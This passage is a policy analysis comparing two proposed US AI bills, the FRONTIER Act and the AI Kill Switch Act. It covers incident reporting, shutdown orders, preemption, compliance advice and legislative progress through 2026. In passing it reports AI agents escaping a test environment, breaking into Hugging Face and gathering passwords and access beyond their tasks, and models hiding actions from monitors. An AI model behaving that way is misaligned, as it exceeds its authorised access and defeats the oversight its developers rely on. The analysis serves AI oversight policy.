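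OpenAI could also dispute that the models pursued an unintended goal, as the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario requires. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, described the model as "just trying to finish its homework". By that description, the model pursued the goal OpenAI had set, and only its methods were unauthorized. However, OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering passwords and access for the group. If the bill did apply, OpenAI's report would have been due by 4 August.

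The sponsors of both bills used the OpenAI incident to promote them. Rep. Ted Lieu's office said in a press release that the AI Kill Switch Act "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the OpenAI incident and the June restriction on Anthropic. Whether the act addresses the OpenAI incident depends on how a court reads the phrase "structured testing".

Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in the press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the FRONTIER Act's incident reports are confidential, and the yearly summary for Congress leaves out company names. The public learned what had happened because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to announce it.

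Neither bill's power to issue orders could have stopped the break-in while it was happening, because OpenAI didn't yet know about it. A report in May might have helped, but only if the company had recognized what its team had seen.

### The June restriction on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because people might misuse them, after researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its statement, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and said nobody had shown the company a case that led to harm.

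DHS could not have issued an order under the AI Kill Switch Act on those facts. Nobody had died, no model had resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from a monitor, and the model was doing what its user asked. DHS might have argued that a model that has been talked out of its safety restrictions is pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. But if the researchers found the weakness by red-teaming, the testing exclusion would have defeated that argument.

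Lieu's press release says the bill deals with models that have "insufficient guardrails", and his op-ed presents the June directive as proof that the government needs the bill. He also writes that DHS could act against a model that poses a catastrophic risk, but the bill doesn't use that term, and it doesn't count weak safeguards as a covered incident. The bill would give the government a better procedure than export law for responding after something had gone wrong, but it would not let the government act beforehand, as the government was trying to do in June.

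The FRONTIER Act allows Commerce to issue an order before any incident. But if Anthropic was right that other public models could do the same work, Commerce would probably have had no grounds to issue one.

Lieu and Obernolte both signed the June letter asking Commerce to explain the directive, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo. Obernolte's bill would require Commerce to give the developer its reasons in writing, while Lieu's would require DHS to explain its decision to Congress but not to the company.

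### Twelve deaths caused by a scheduling error

Suppose a hospital network uses Marlow's model to dispatch ambulances. After an update, the model starts sending them to the wrong addresses, and 12 patients die before anyone notices.

This is a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act, whose definition requires at least 10 deaths caused by conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend. Marlow would have 15 days to report it, and DHS could order the company to disable the dispatch feature or return to the earlier version. If human dispatchers had approved each route, Marlow might argue that they, not the model, had caused the deaths.

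The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce no power to act in this case, because twelve deaths are too few to qualify and a routing error isn't one of the listed kinds of incident. Marlow probably wouldn't have to tell Commerce what had happened, because the model had neither escaped control nor deceived anyone. The 24-hour report to law enforcement is also required only for critical safety incidents.

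If Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, states might be unable to fill this gap. Read literally, the bill's ban on state incident-reporting rules would prevent them from requiring Marlow to report the deaths.

The two bills also measure financial harm differently. The FRONTIER Act counts property damage above $1 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act counts "economic damages" of at least $100 million, which would probably include lost business. If Marlow's model wrongly canceled airline bookings and cost the airlines $150 million in sales, DHS could act even though nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.

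### Released weights on strangers' computers

Suppose Marlow publishes a model's weights, and a criminal group runs a copy on its own machines to attack banks. Because the group is only a user of the model, neither bill would let the government order it to stop. Ordinary criminal law would still apply to the attacks.

Publishing weights counts as deployment under the FRONTIER Act, so Commerce could forbid a planned release if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. An order to the developer can be fully effective only before the weights are released. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS would have to wait for an incident, by which time thousands of people might have copies.

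After the release, Marlow might still have to report to Commerce if it learned that a copy had gone out of control. The duty covers incidents involving "a frontier model of such developer" and doesn't require the developer to be running the model. Commerce could learn of the danger this way but could stop only Marlow and anyone working with it.

If the group fine-tuned the model, the literal reading that would make Tern a frontier developer would apply to the group too, and Commerce might also be able to serve an emergency order on it directly. That would help only if Commerce could find the group and it operated within reach of American courts.

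DHS could not order a cloud company to stop the group's copy of the model if the company had only rented out chips, because the company would not be offering the model to anyone.

### Ten days of defying an order

Suppose a company commits a single continuing violation of an emergency order for ten days. Its maximum civil penalty would be $100 million under the FRONTIER Act and $200 million under the AI Kill Switch Act. How much that hurts depends on the company's size:

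| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum for ten days | $100 million | $200 million |
| Share of ten days' revenue, for a company earning $2 billion a year | 182 percent | 365 percent |
| Share of ten days' revenue, for a company earning $40 billion a year | 9 percent | 18 percent |
| Prison | Up to 10 years if willful | None |

For the larger company, the threat of prison probably makes the FRONTIER Act the stronger deterrent despite its smaller fine.

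The fines could also be closer than the table suggests. The FRONTIER Act sets its maximum per violation, so a company that broke two restrictions for ten days might owe $200 million. Its penalties also apply to anyone who knowingly helps with a violation, such as a cloud provider. The AI Kill Switch Act penalizes only the covered company, but its 30-day correction rule wouldn't excuse one that refused to obey.

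### Whether Homeland Security could still act if both bills passed

Most provisions of the two bills could operate together. Companies would build their off switches under CISA's rule, write their safety frameworks for Commerce and report some incidents to both departments. The bills conflict because the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause allows only Commerce to impose restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk unless another law expressly refers to section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to it.

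The clause protects only frontier developers and their frontier models. DHS could still give orders to a covered company that had trained no frontier model, or issue orders about a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. CISA's general rule requiring off switches should also survive, because it wouldn't depend on a finding that a particular model was about to cause a catastrophe.

Whether the clause covers an order to a frontier developer depends on why DHS acts. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the clause as covering restrictions on "imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds", while DHS's power depends on an incident that has already happened. An order after the 12 ambulance deaths would clearly fall outside the clause, because the error couldn't count as a catastrophic risk under the bill.

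Now suppose that Marlow's model escapes the company's control and starts attacking power companies. DHS could base a shutdown on the loss of control, which has already happened. But it would be shutting the model down mainly to prevent the next attack, and the clause applies even if catastrophic risk is only a substantial part of the reason. So Marlow could argue that only Commerce had the power to act.

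DHS would have trouble answering that argument because the AI Kill Switch Act requires an order to be proportionate to the incident. To defend a complete shutdown, DHS would have to show that the danger was grave, but the graver the danger, the more clearly the decision belongs to Commerce. DHS's authority would therefore be less secure in a real emergency than in a minor incident.

An official could try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as the risk from foreign military intelligence services that Commerce cited in June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to "diversion risks" when he withdrew those export controls.

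A developer could point to signs that this was not the whole reason. The restriction covered foreigners from every country, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented for that reason. The essay on the Harvard Law Review blog noted that the letter never specified which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic had also blocked a jailbreak before Commerce lifted the controls, which suggests that the officials cared about what the model could do for any user. But Mayer Brown found some factual basis for the concern about foreign intelligence services, so a court might have accepted the government's reason.

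The bills would also send disputes to different courts. A company would challenge a DHS order in the D.C. Circuit, but a claim that an order violates the exclusivity clause would go to the district court. Marlow might have to file both cases at once, and the DHS order would remain in force unless one of the courts suspended it.

### Whether the order of enactment would matter

If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act first and the FRONTIER Act later, it is fairly clear that DHS would lose its power to impose restrictions on these grounds, because under the later law no other provision would authorize them.

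The question would be harder if the bills were enacted in the reverse order. One Congress can't bind the next, and the Supreme Court held in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that a later law can override an earlier one by implication, even if the earlier law demands an express statement. DHS could argue that Congress is unlikely to have created a shutdown power that was unavailable in the most dangerous cases. But courts are reluctant to find that one law has repealed part of another by implication when they can give effect to both. Here they could do that by leaving the lesser incidents to DHS and the catastrophes to Commerce.

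Congress might also pass both together as parts of a larger bill. Courts would then treat them as one scheme and would probably divide responsibilities between them in the same way, since neither part would have been enacted later to change the other. In every case, a developer would have a serious argument to make when the government most needed a quick answer.

### A one-line repair, or a merged bill

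Congress could settle the question by adding the words "notwithstanding section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act" to the start of the provision that authorizes DHS to issue orders. Merely mentioning section 8 might not be enough. That would meet the requirement for an express reference, but neighboring sentences would still make section 8 the exclusive means and any order issued outside it unenforceable. The reference would also have to appear in the provision that authorizes orders, not in a general statement of purpose.

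This repair would resolve the conflict wholly in favor of DHS. If the government believed that Marlow's model threatened a catastrophe and a covered incident had occurred, it could act through DHS and avoid the hearing, written finding and expiry date that the FRONTIER Act guarantees. A slightly longer amendment could apply those protections to DHS orders too. Congress could instead let DHS stop a model for a few days while Commerce decided whether to issue its own order.

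A more ambitious proposal is to combine the best parts of the two bills' powers to issue orders. The AI Kill Switch Act would supply the duty to build a switch in advance, the checks that a company has obeyed an order, and the wider list of incidents. The FRONTIER Act would supply its coverage of training and internal use, the power to act before an incident, the time limits, and the conditions for lifting an order.

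If a merged bill combined the wider list of incidents with the FRONTIER Act's delay before court review, an official could suspend a leading model for six weeks because it had once hidden an action from a monitor. The bill could prevent this by reserving full suspension for deaths or a threatened catastrophe and allowing only narrower measures, such as disabling one feature, after lesser incidents. It would also have to specify which department was in charge.

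## What lawyers told companies from July 2026 on

Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, gave the most detailed published advice on the AI Kill Switch Act. In an interview with TechTarget after the bill was introduced, she advised chief information officers to plan how they would slow or stop the AI their companies use, even before any law required it.

Bhargava reads the bill as broader than the state safety laws because it also covers companies whose systems incorporate a frontier model. But she thinks the model's developer would bear most of the burden, since a company that builds on the model can offer a shutdown control only if the model supports one. Companies that only buy software with something like ChatGPT inside have no control over the model itself. She thinks a later version of the bill may make it clearer that it doesn't target them.

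She didn't discuss the FRONTIER Act, and few law firms compared the two bills. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August, summarizes both without comparing them or giving advice. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* puts both on a watch list, below seven action steps that mostly concern state law. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a briefing of 8 September, covers only the AI Kill Switch Act. Mintz's *AI* (2026), a report of 7 August, mentions neither bill, though both had been introduced two weeks earlier. None of these firms told clients what to do if Commerce and Homeland Security (DHS) both claimed the power to stop the same model.

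### Developers

Shumaker advises companies to compare the California, New York and Illinois laws and build a single compliance program that satisfies all three and can adapt to later rules.

That is sensible preparation for the FRONTIER Act too, even though the bill would displace much of the state law, because its sponsors borrowed most of the state definitions. Shumaker doesn't explain what a developer would have to change. The bill's text suggests the following:

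| Existing state-law work | What the FRONTIER Act would change |
|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Add the risk that a model helps make cyber weapons, and check the framework against Commerce's minimum requirements |
| Incident reports | Also report stolen weights and loss of control when nobody has been hurt |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Have the auditor check compliance with the company's own framework; the largest developers also hire a licensed assessor |
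| Ownership details filed in New York and Illinois | Register with Commerce |
| Whistleblower channels in California and Illinois | Nothing, because those state rules would probably survive |

No firm explained how a developer could check whether it meets the thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer close to a higher tier would need to add up its revenue and AI spending every month. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, it would need records of how many chip-hours it used and when, to calculate their cost at whatever price DHS chose. It would also need a defensible way to separate AI revenue from other sales.

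Shumaker advises companies to align their incident-reporting procedures with Illinois's deadlines of 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The FRONTIER Act uses the same two deadlines. Another bill in Steptoe's tracker, Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), would allow seven days, and the AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15. A developer that could meet Illinois's deadlines would also meet the deadlines in all three bills, but it would still need to know which events each law covered and which agency to tell.

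Companies should check those details in the bills themselves, because some of the firms' summaries are wrong or incomplete. Shumaker lists "24-hour critical incident reporting" under the FRONTIER Act without mentioning the ordinary 72-hour deadline. Steptoe says the bill bars state laws on transparency about catastrophic risk, but doesn't mention that the bar also covers audits and incident reports. A developer relying on that summary might wrongly expect state incident-reporting rules to survive.

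Faegre Drinker's error could cause more trouble. According to its briefing, a company would have to report to DHS within 15 days of using one of its shutdown capabilities, but the House text would require a report within 15 days of learning of a covered incident. A developer that followed the briefing might file a report every time it suspended a spammer's account. It might also fail to report that a model had hidden its actions from a monitor, if it had left the model running.

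Bhargava warned that shutdown controls would be costly and difficult to build, and that some existing systems lack them. Faegre Drinker thought the bill could encourage companies to police how customers use their models. Neither told developers to rehearse a shutdown, but a useful rehearsal would follow the bill's list of duties. Staff would suspend one account, cut off all users and then stop the model, while preserving its weights and records and notifying customers. They should also practice stopping the model by hand, since OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when the company needed it in September.

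### Companies that build on another company's model

Some companies had already begun asking AI suppliers for the contractual equivalent of a kill switch. Bhargava summed up their position as "I need to be able to make it stop." She said they were asking because large companies don't always know when a supplier has turned on an AI feature in software they already use, and because they can't unplug software that runs on the supplier's machines.

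Shumaker recommends contract terms that require suppliers to:

- certify that they comply with the law;
- provide their transparency reports and summaries of their audits;
- notify the customer of safety incidents within a set time.

Those terms would inform a customer about a supplier's safety record, but they wouldn't keep the customer's product running during a shutdown. Neither bill compensates customers or allocates their losses, so the contract would have to. A company that builds on Marlow's model could ask Marlow, the hypothetical developer, to pass on any government warning or order at once, keep an earlier version of the model available, and stop charging during a suspension.

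The builder would need matching terms with its own customers. Many commercial contracts excuse a party that can't perform because of a government order. If Marlow's contract had such a clause and the builder's contracts with its customers did not, Marlow would owe nothing while the builder paid for the outage. The builder would also want the right to switch to another model without asking each customer's permission.

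TechTarget also asked Bhargava who is responsible if a company fine-tunes a supplier's model with its own data and the result causes harm. She said contracts are important for dividing liability, but proving what caused the harm would be complicated because the model, the data and the company's controls all interact. Some states won't accept the defense that the AI was to blame. She expects more states to reject developers' and users' arguments that they didn't control the model.

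A contract can make Marlow reimburse the builder, but it usually doesn't stop an injured outsider from suing the builder. Congress could also change the rules through the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill listed in Steptoe's tracker that would set a federal liability standard for developers and deployers and create a right to sue.

Shumaker also warns anyone buying an AI company to check whether the target could count as a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act. Fine-tuning someone else's frontier model might be enough, so a buyer should ask about that as well as original training.

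### Ordinary business users

Bhargava advises companies that use AI but don't build it to decide in advance when to slow or stop a system, and by how much. The government makes that decision under the bill, whereas the customer makes it under a contractual right to stop a system. Bhargava cautioned against responses so drastic that they "completely debilitate the technology that you invested in".

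For example, a shop whose chatbot starts promising refunds it shouldn't could stop it from handling refunds but let it keep answering questions about opening hours. If the chatbot revealed customers' addresses, the shop would want to turn it off entirely. Someone needs the authority to make that choice at night or on a weekend.

The trade press, more than lawyers, advised companies to prepare for a government-ordered AI shutdown. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warned that an order could take an essential system offline without notice, and suggested a backup that can immediately switch to another model. Anthropic's customers had experienced something similar when the company withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

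In June, an older Anthropic model would have been an adequate backup for many tasks because the company's other models stayed available, but that might not work next time. An order under the FRONTIER Act would normally also stop a customer's fine-tuned version of the model. A model from a different developer is a safer backup, but it may answer the same request differently. The customer would need to test the backup on real work beforehand and keep instructions and data in a form both models can use.

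Shumaker's first recommended step, mapping which suppliers could be frontier developers, is useful here. A company might buy its customer-service software and its document search from different suppliers, then find that both run on Marlow's model. Each supplier could then be useless as a backup for the other.

Companies should also plan for government action under other laws. Faegre Drinker reported that on 27 August a federal court struck down the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The designation had threatened to exclude Anthropic's products from defense contracting, so a defense contractor could have had to replace a model that still worked normally for everyone else.

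### A hospital software firm loses its supplier's model

Suppose Alder, a company with $60 million of annual revenue, sells software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Forty hospitals use the software, which sends each prescription to Marlow's model over the internet. Alder is too small to be covered by the AI Kill Switch Act, and it isn't a frontier developer, but an order against Marlow would stop Alder's product.

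In the first case, Commerce finds that the model could help criminals make a catastrophic cyber weapon and suspends it under the FRONTIER Act. In the second, the model has hidden actions from Marlow's monitors, and DHS orders a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act. The texts of the two bills would give Alder very different notice:

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the order | To Marlow only, and not if the danger is too urgent | None required |
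| Notice to Alder after the order | None required | From Marlow, as soon as practicable |
| Publication | Only once an order becomes final, up to 45 days later | None required |
| End date | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | None |
| Who can ask the department to reconsider | Marlow | Marlow, within 48 hours |

Under the FRONTIER Act, Alder might first learn of the suspension when its requests started to fail. Section 8 doesn't forbid Marlow from telling customers about a warning or an order, so Alder's contract could require Marlow to tell it the same day. If Commerce gave Marlow three days to fix the problem, Alder would then have three days to prepare.

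Alder would have no right to a hearing at Commerce, but it could ask Marlow to apply for a partial lifting of the order, because the House text allows restrictions limited to particular users or purposes. Commerce would have 14 days to answer. It might agree to exempt hospitals, since checking prescriptions has little to do with cyber weapons.

Alder could face the same daily penalties as Marlow if it ran a licensed copy of the model on its own servers, knew about the order, and kept the copy running with Marlow's help.

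Alder would be better off under the AI Kill Switch Act, because Marlow would have to tell it about the order and how it might affect Alder. But this notice could arrive after the model had stopped. Marlow would also have to notify other operators and users where practicable, though it may not know which hospitals or doctors use Alder's software. Alder would probably have to tell them itself, and it couldn't say when the service would return unless DHS had set a date.

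Alder also couldn't count on DHS to arrange a fallback, because the bill doesn't require one when the department issues an order.

So Alder would need its own backup, perhaps a conventional database of known drug interactions. The backup should be able to run for months, because a FRONTIER Act suspension could last more than four months even without a renewal. The software should also show doctors clearly when the AI check is off, because a doctor who saw no warning might assume that a drug combination was safe.

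### Whether to act before Congress does

None of the lawyers advised companies to wait for Congress to act, but they disagreed about how seriously to take federal legislation. In *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (9 June 2026), Brooks Pierce saw momentum in the House draft and that month's executive order, and advised companies that develop or deploy AI to follow both closely and prepare for more active federal regulation. By August, Mintz reported that many people expected the draft to die in committee, and concluded that companies would have to keep building compliance programs for several state laws.

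Shumaker took a middle position, telling companies to prepare under the state laws now, monitor the federal bills and expect arguments over preemption to continue through 2027. Bhargava gave the least weight to any particular bill. She said thousands of AI bills appear every year and most fail, so companies should start from their own risks and treat legislation as a possible minimum.

Shumaker's advice makes sense for a large developer, because it adds little cost for a company that already has to follow California's law. Bhargava's advice is more practical for a business that only uses AI, because a tested backup is also useful during an ordinary outage or a dispute with a supplier. Contract terms are easiest to get before signing or at renewal, when the supplier still wants the business.

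Some preparation for the federal bills can wait. A developer can't hire a licensed assessor until Commerce has licensed one, and designing a shutdown system around a DHS rule that doesn't exist would be premature.

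## What happened to the bills from August to December 2026

Neither bill is known to have left committee in the four months after its introduction. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast, which still described the FRONTIER Act "as introduced". Both bills will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

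### Committees and cosponsors

The FRONTIER Act went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. The bill-tracking site LegiScan showed no further action as of 9 September. The bill then had six sponsors: Republicans Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin, and Democrats Trahan, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) had listed Obernolte and five cosponsors in July, so nobody had joined in seven weeks. The House spends most of August in recess, which partly explains the lack of movement.

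Subramanyam wanted to move faster, and in August he pushed for a September markup, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Because OpenAI's agent had escaped, he also wanted to add language on containing models. This would fill a gap in the bill, which requires companies to report a loss of control but has no specific rule on keeping a model inside its test environment.

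Other AI bills got through committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was almost certainly not one of them, although the article's subheading mentions a similar-sounding measure on transparency, incident reports and outside audits. No committee had voted on the Act by 9 September, and a press release from Trahan's office a week later mentioned no step after its introduction in July.

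Obernolte had more success with a narrower bill, which would write CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, into law. The Science Committee approved it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If even bills like that one were waiting for a floor vote in September, a committee vote alone would not have gotten the FRONTIER Act through the House.

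On 16 September, ten House members asked House leaders to act on AI legislation. The signers included Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, but not Moran, the Republican sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Seven of the ten were Democrats. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), they called the recent incidents "warning shots" and said that the House could immediately take up legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency. They wanted progress on bills that committees had approved and on bills ready for committee consideration. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were still awaiting committee consideration.

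### More incidents and a resignation

By early August, models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests. In the CNBC interview that his office republished, Lieu used these incidents to argue that Congress needed to get his bill "across the finish line this year". But the bill might not cover them, because it excludes structured testing and they began in tests, as OpenAI's did.

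In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The following Monday, AI-related stocks fell worldwide after leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development.

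The resignation had more effect in the Senate than in the House. According to LaCasse, people familiar with a bipartisan Senate negotiation said Coxon's warning had largely motivated it. In the House, Lieu responded to the resignation by repeating that any federal safety law should include a kill switch. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told OpenAI that his subcommittee would investigate the Hugging Face break-in, called the test that led to it "reckless", and sent the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October.

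### What the companies and the White House wanted

On 9 September, the day it called for mandatory national rules, OpenAI emailed several congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". LaCasse listed three other parts of the company's strategy: supporting state laws that strengthen AI safety, agreeing on industry standards with other laboratories, and building global standards even if that slowed progress on what models can do.

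That gave the sponsors a useful opportunity, but OpenAI did not commit to either House bill. OpenAI's support for state laws is hard to reconcile with the FRONTIER Act's bar on state rules, at least if those laws impose audits or reporting duties on developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave such laws in place, but it includes none of the testing needed for the "capability-based" system OpenAI said it wanted.

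Anthropic's position dated from June, before either bill existed, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is closer to this than the AI Kill Switch Act, because the Commerce Department could act before any harm occurred. But neither bill requires testing before a model's release, so Amodei's proposal does not imply support for either.

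The White House was less receptive. On 14 September President Trump said that existing authorities already gave the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Rozen took this to mean he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI. But Trump was speaking about regulation in general, and he could still accept a bill that gave him something he wanted, such as a bar on state laws. Even so, his remark gave Republicans less reason to spend time on either bill.

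Trump's administration was relying on the voluntary reviews he had ordered in June. It met AI companies on 4 August to discuss the new framework, then gave a few of them a general outline without publishing the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the administration to release information about the framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the document under the Freedom of Information Act, LaCasse reported. Trump's claim was hard to assess while the terms were secret, because members of Congress couldn't publicly compare the framework with the two bills.

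### The rival bill in the Senate

The Senate negotiation had more powerful backers than either House bill. John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, controlled the Senate's schedule. Ted Cruz of Texas, another Republican, chaired the Commerce Committee, which would handle the bill. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota led for the Democrats. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

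The negotiators were still debating the bill's contents. According to Rozen, whose account came mainly from Senate aides and lobbyists, the bill would give AI companies a "duty of care", an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could ask a company for proof that it was doing so, and could send government auditors to test its products. The government might also be able to block the release of a model it considered unsafe. Companies could challenge that decision in federal court, though the negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks.

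| | Senate proposal, September | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable steps to prevent harm | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents | Keep the means to stop a system |
| Who checks | Government auditors | Private auditors and licensed assessors | DHS, after an order |
| When the government could stop a model | If it considered a release unsafe | If there was an imminent catastrophic risk | After a covered incident |
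| State laws | Blocks some | Blocks some | No general bar |

The proposal resembled the FRONTIER Act more than the AI Kill Switch Act. It put Commerce in charge, allowed action before an incident and displaced some state law, and none of its reported provisions required companies to build an off switch. The senators did not necessarily borrow from the House text, since the June draft had already combined Commerce oversight with a bar on state laws, and the government had used Commerce to restrict Anthropic's models that month.

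The duty of care was the largest departure from the House bills. Suppose Marlow, the hypothetical developer, could install a $5 million filter that would greatly reduce the chance of its model helping to make a cyber weapon. An assessor could approve Marlow's safeguards without the filter under the FRONTIER Act if the model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A duty of care would let Commerce ask why Marlow had not taken a cheap and obvious precaution. But the reported proposal didn't define "reasonable" care, and unless Congress or Commerce did, Marlow wouldn't know in advance what the law required.

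On 16 September a coalition of safety and consumer groups wrote to Thune and to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. The letter, published by ARI (2026), asked for:

- binding safety standards set by the government instead of by companies;
- mandatory and independent evaluations of advanced models;
- a federal minimum that states could exceed.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would only partly meet these demands. Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but companies would choose their own risk thresholds within them. Only the largest developers would need someone outside the company to judge their safeguards, and states could not add stricter versions of the duties the bill covers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let states go further, but it sets no safety standards for models and requires no independent evaluations. Several of the groups that signed had endorsed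 one of the two House bills, so they evidently saw those bills as a start.

On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar told Semafor that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November election. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). He added that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress. The negotiators had not yet introduced a bill, and it was unclear whether they could do so before the election.

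Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wanted to ban the development of superintelligence. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce a kill switch bill on 16 September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. A Republican bill in the Senate could help Lieu politically, but it would save Congress time only if its text matched that of Lieu's bill. None of these proposals had a timetable for a vote.

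In October Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, unveiled a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Cantwell had also been giving her views on the talks between Klobuchar and Cruz. Her separate plan suggests that Democrats on the committee had not united behind whatever the two were discussing.

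### The November election

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November midterm elections. They immediately began planning bills on AI systems and data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) lists independent testing of advanced AI, stronger consumer protection and rules on companies' liability among the plans. Compulsory independent testing would go further than the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't expressly require assessors to test a model.

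The result gives Republicans who want to block state AI laws a reason to make a deal before 3 January, while their party still decides what reaches the floor. A Democratic Congress is likely to offer them less. Democrats now have a reason to hold out for a stronger bill in January. This conflict affects the AI Kill Switch Act less because the bill doesn't bar state safety laws, but without such a bar it offers Republicans little in return for accepting a new power over companies.

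Lieu nevertheless wanted a vote before the new Congress, and on 9 November he called his bill a "common sense idea" that Congress could pass in the lame-duck session. Nine days later House Democrats elected him caucus chair by acclamation, Broadband Breakfast reported. He takes up the post, the fourth-highest in the party's House leadership, in January. It will give him a say in the majority's agenda, but he will not be able to schedule a vote alone.

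In the previous Congress, Lieu was also co-chair of a bipartisan House task force on AI chaired by Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's main Republican sponsor. Their work together could help if the sponsors decide to combine their bills, but it hasn't yet led to an agreement on state law.

### Lieu's broader bill and Trahan's federal floor

Lieu was also drafting what he called "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill". At an event in Washington on 1 December, he said he would release it before the end of the year. *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 8 December that he compared his approach to HIPAA, the 1996 federal law on medical privacy. HIPAA sets a national minimum and generally leaves stricter state laws on patient privacy in force. Lawyers often call this a federal floor, as opposed to a ceiling that states may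 not exceed.

He also wanted Congress to write broad standards and leave the details to agencies, since specific requirements in a statute could become outdated. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly do this by letting CISA redefine which companies and systems it covers. But agencies could also weaken the rules, and Trump's appointees would run those agencies until January 2029.

Lieu's testing and auditing bill would overlap with much of the FRONTIER Act. He disagreed with that bill mainly over preemption. In December 2025 he had said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard". By November 2026 he was saying he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would do this for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

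Trahan then moved toward the same position. On 19 November she published a section-by-section summary of a proposal that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal rules and displace weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast noted that no bill text had been published. If the final wording matched the summary, it would reverse the most disputed part of the FRONTIER Act.

Three cases show what could change:

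| State rule | FRONTIER Act as introduced | With a federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| California's duty to publish a safety framework, in the year before the federal duty starts | Blocked | Probably survives, because no federal duty would yet apply |
| California's framework duty for a developer with $2 billion of annual revenue and $900 million of AI spending over 36 months | Blocked | Probably survives, because the federal duty would not cover the company |
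| California's 15-day deadline for incident reports | Blocked | Probably blocked, because the federal deadline is 72 hours |

The wording would still matter a lot. A court might compare the two systems rule by rule or as a whole, and some rules would be stricter in one respect and looser in another. For example, a state could require a report within 48 hours but only after a death, while the federal rule would allow more time but cover many more incidents. A bill could avoid such disputes by letting states enforce any duty that a company can meet while also obeying federal law.

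A floor would answer ARI's main objections, but it would take away much of what the bill offered companies and Republicans. Obernolte and Trahan had argued in June for one national framework, but with a floor, developers would again have to track each state's additions. For the revised bill to remain bipartisan, Obernolte would have to accept that change or Trahan would have to find another Republican partner.

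### What either bill needs before 3 January

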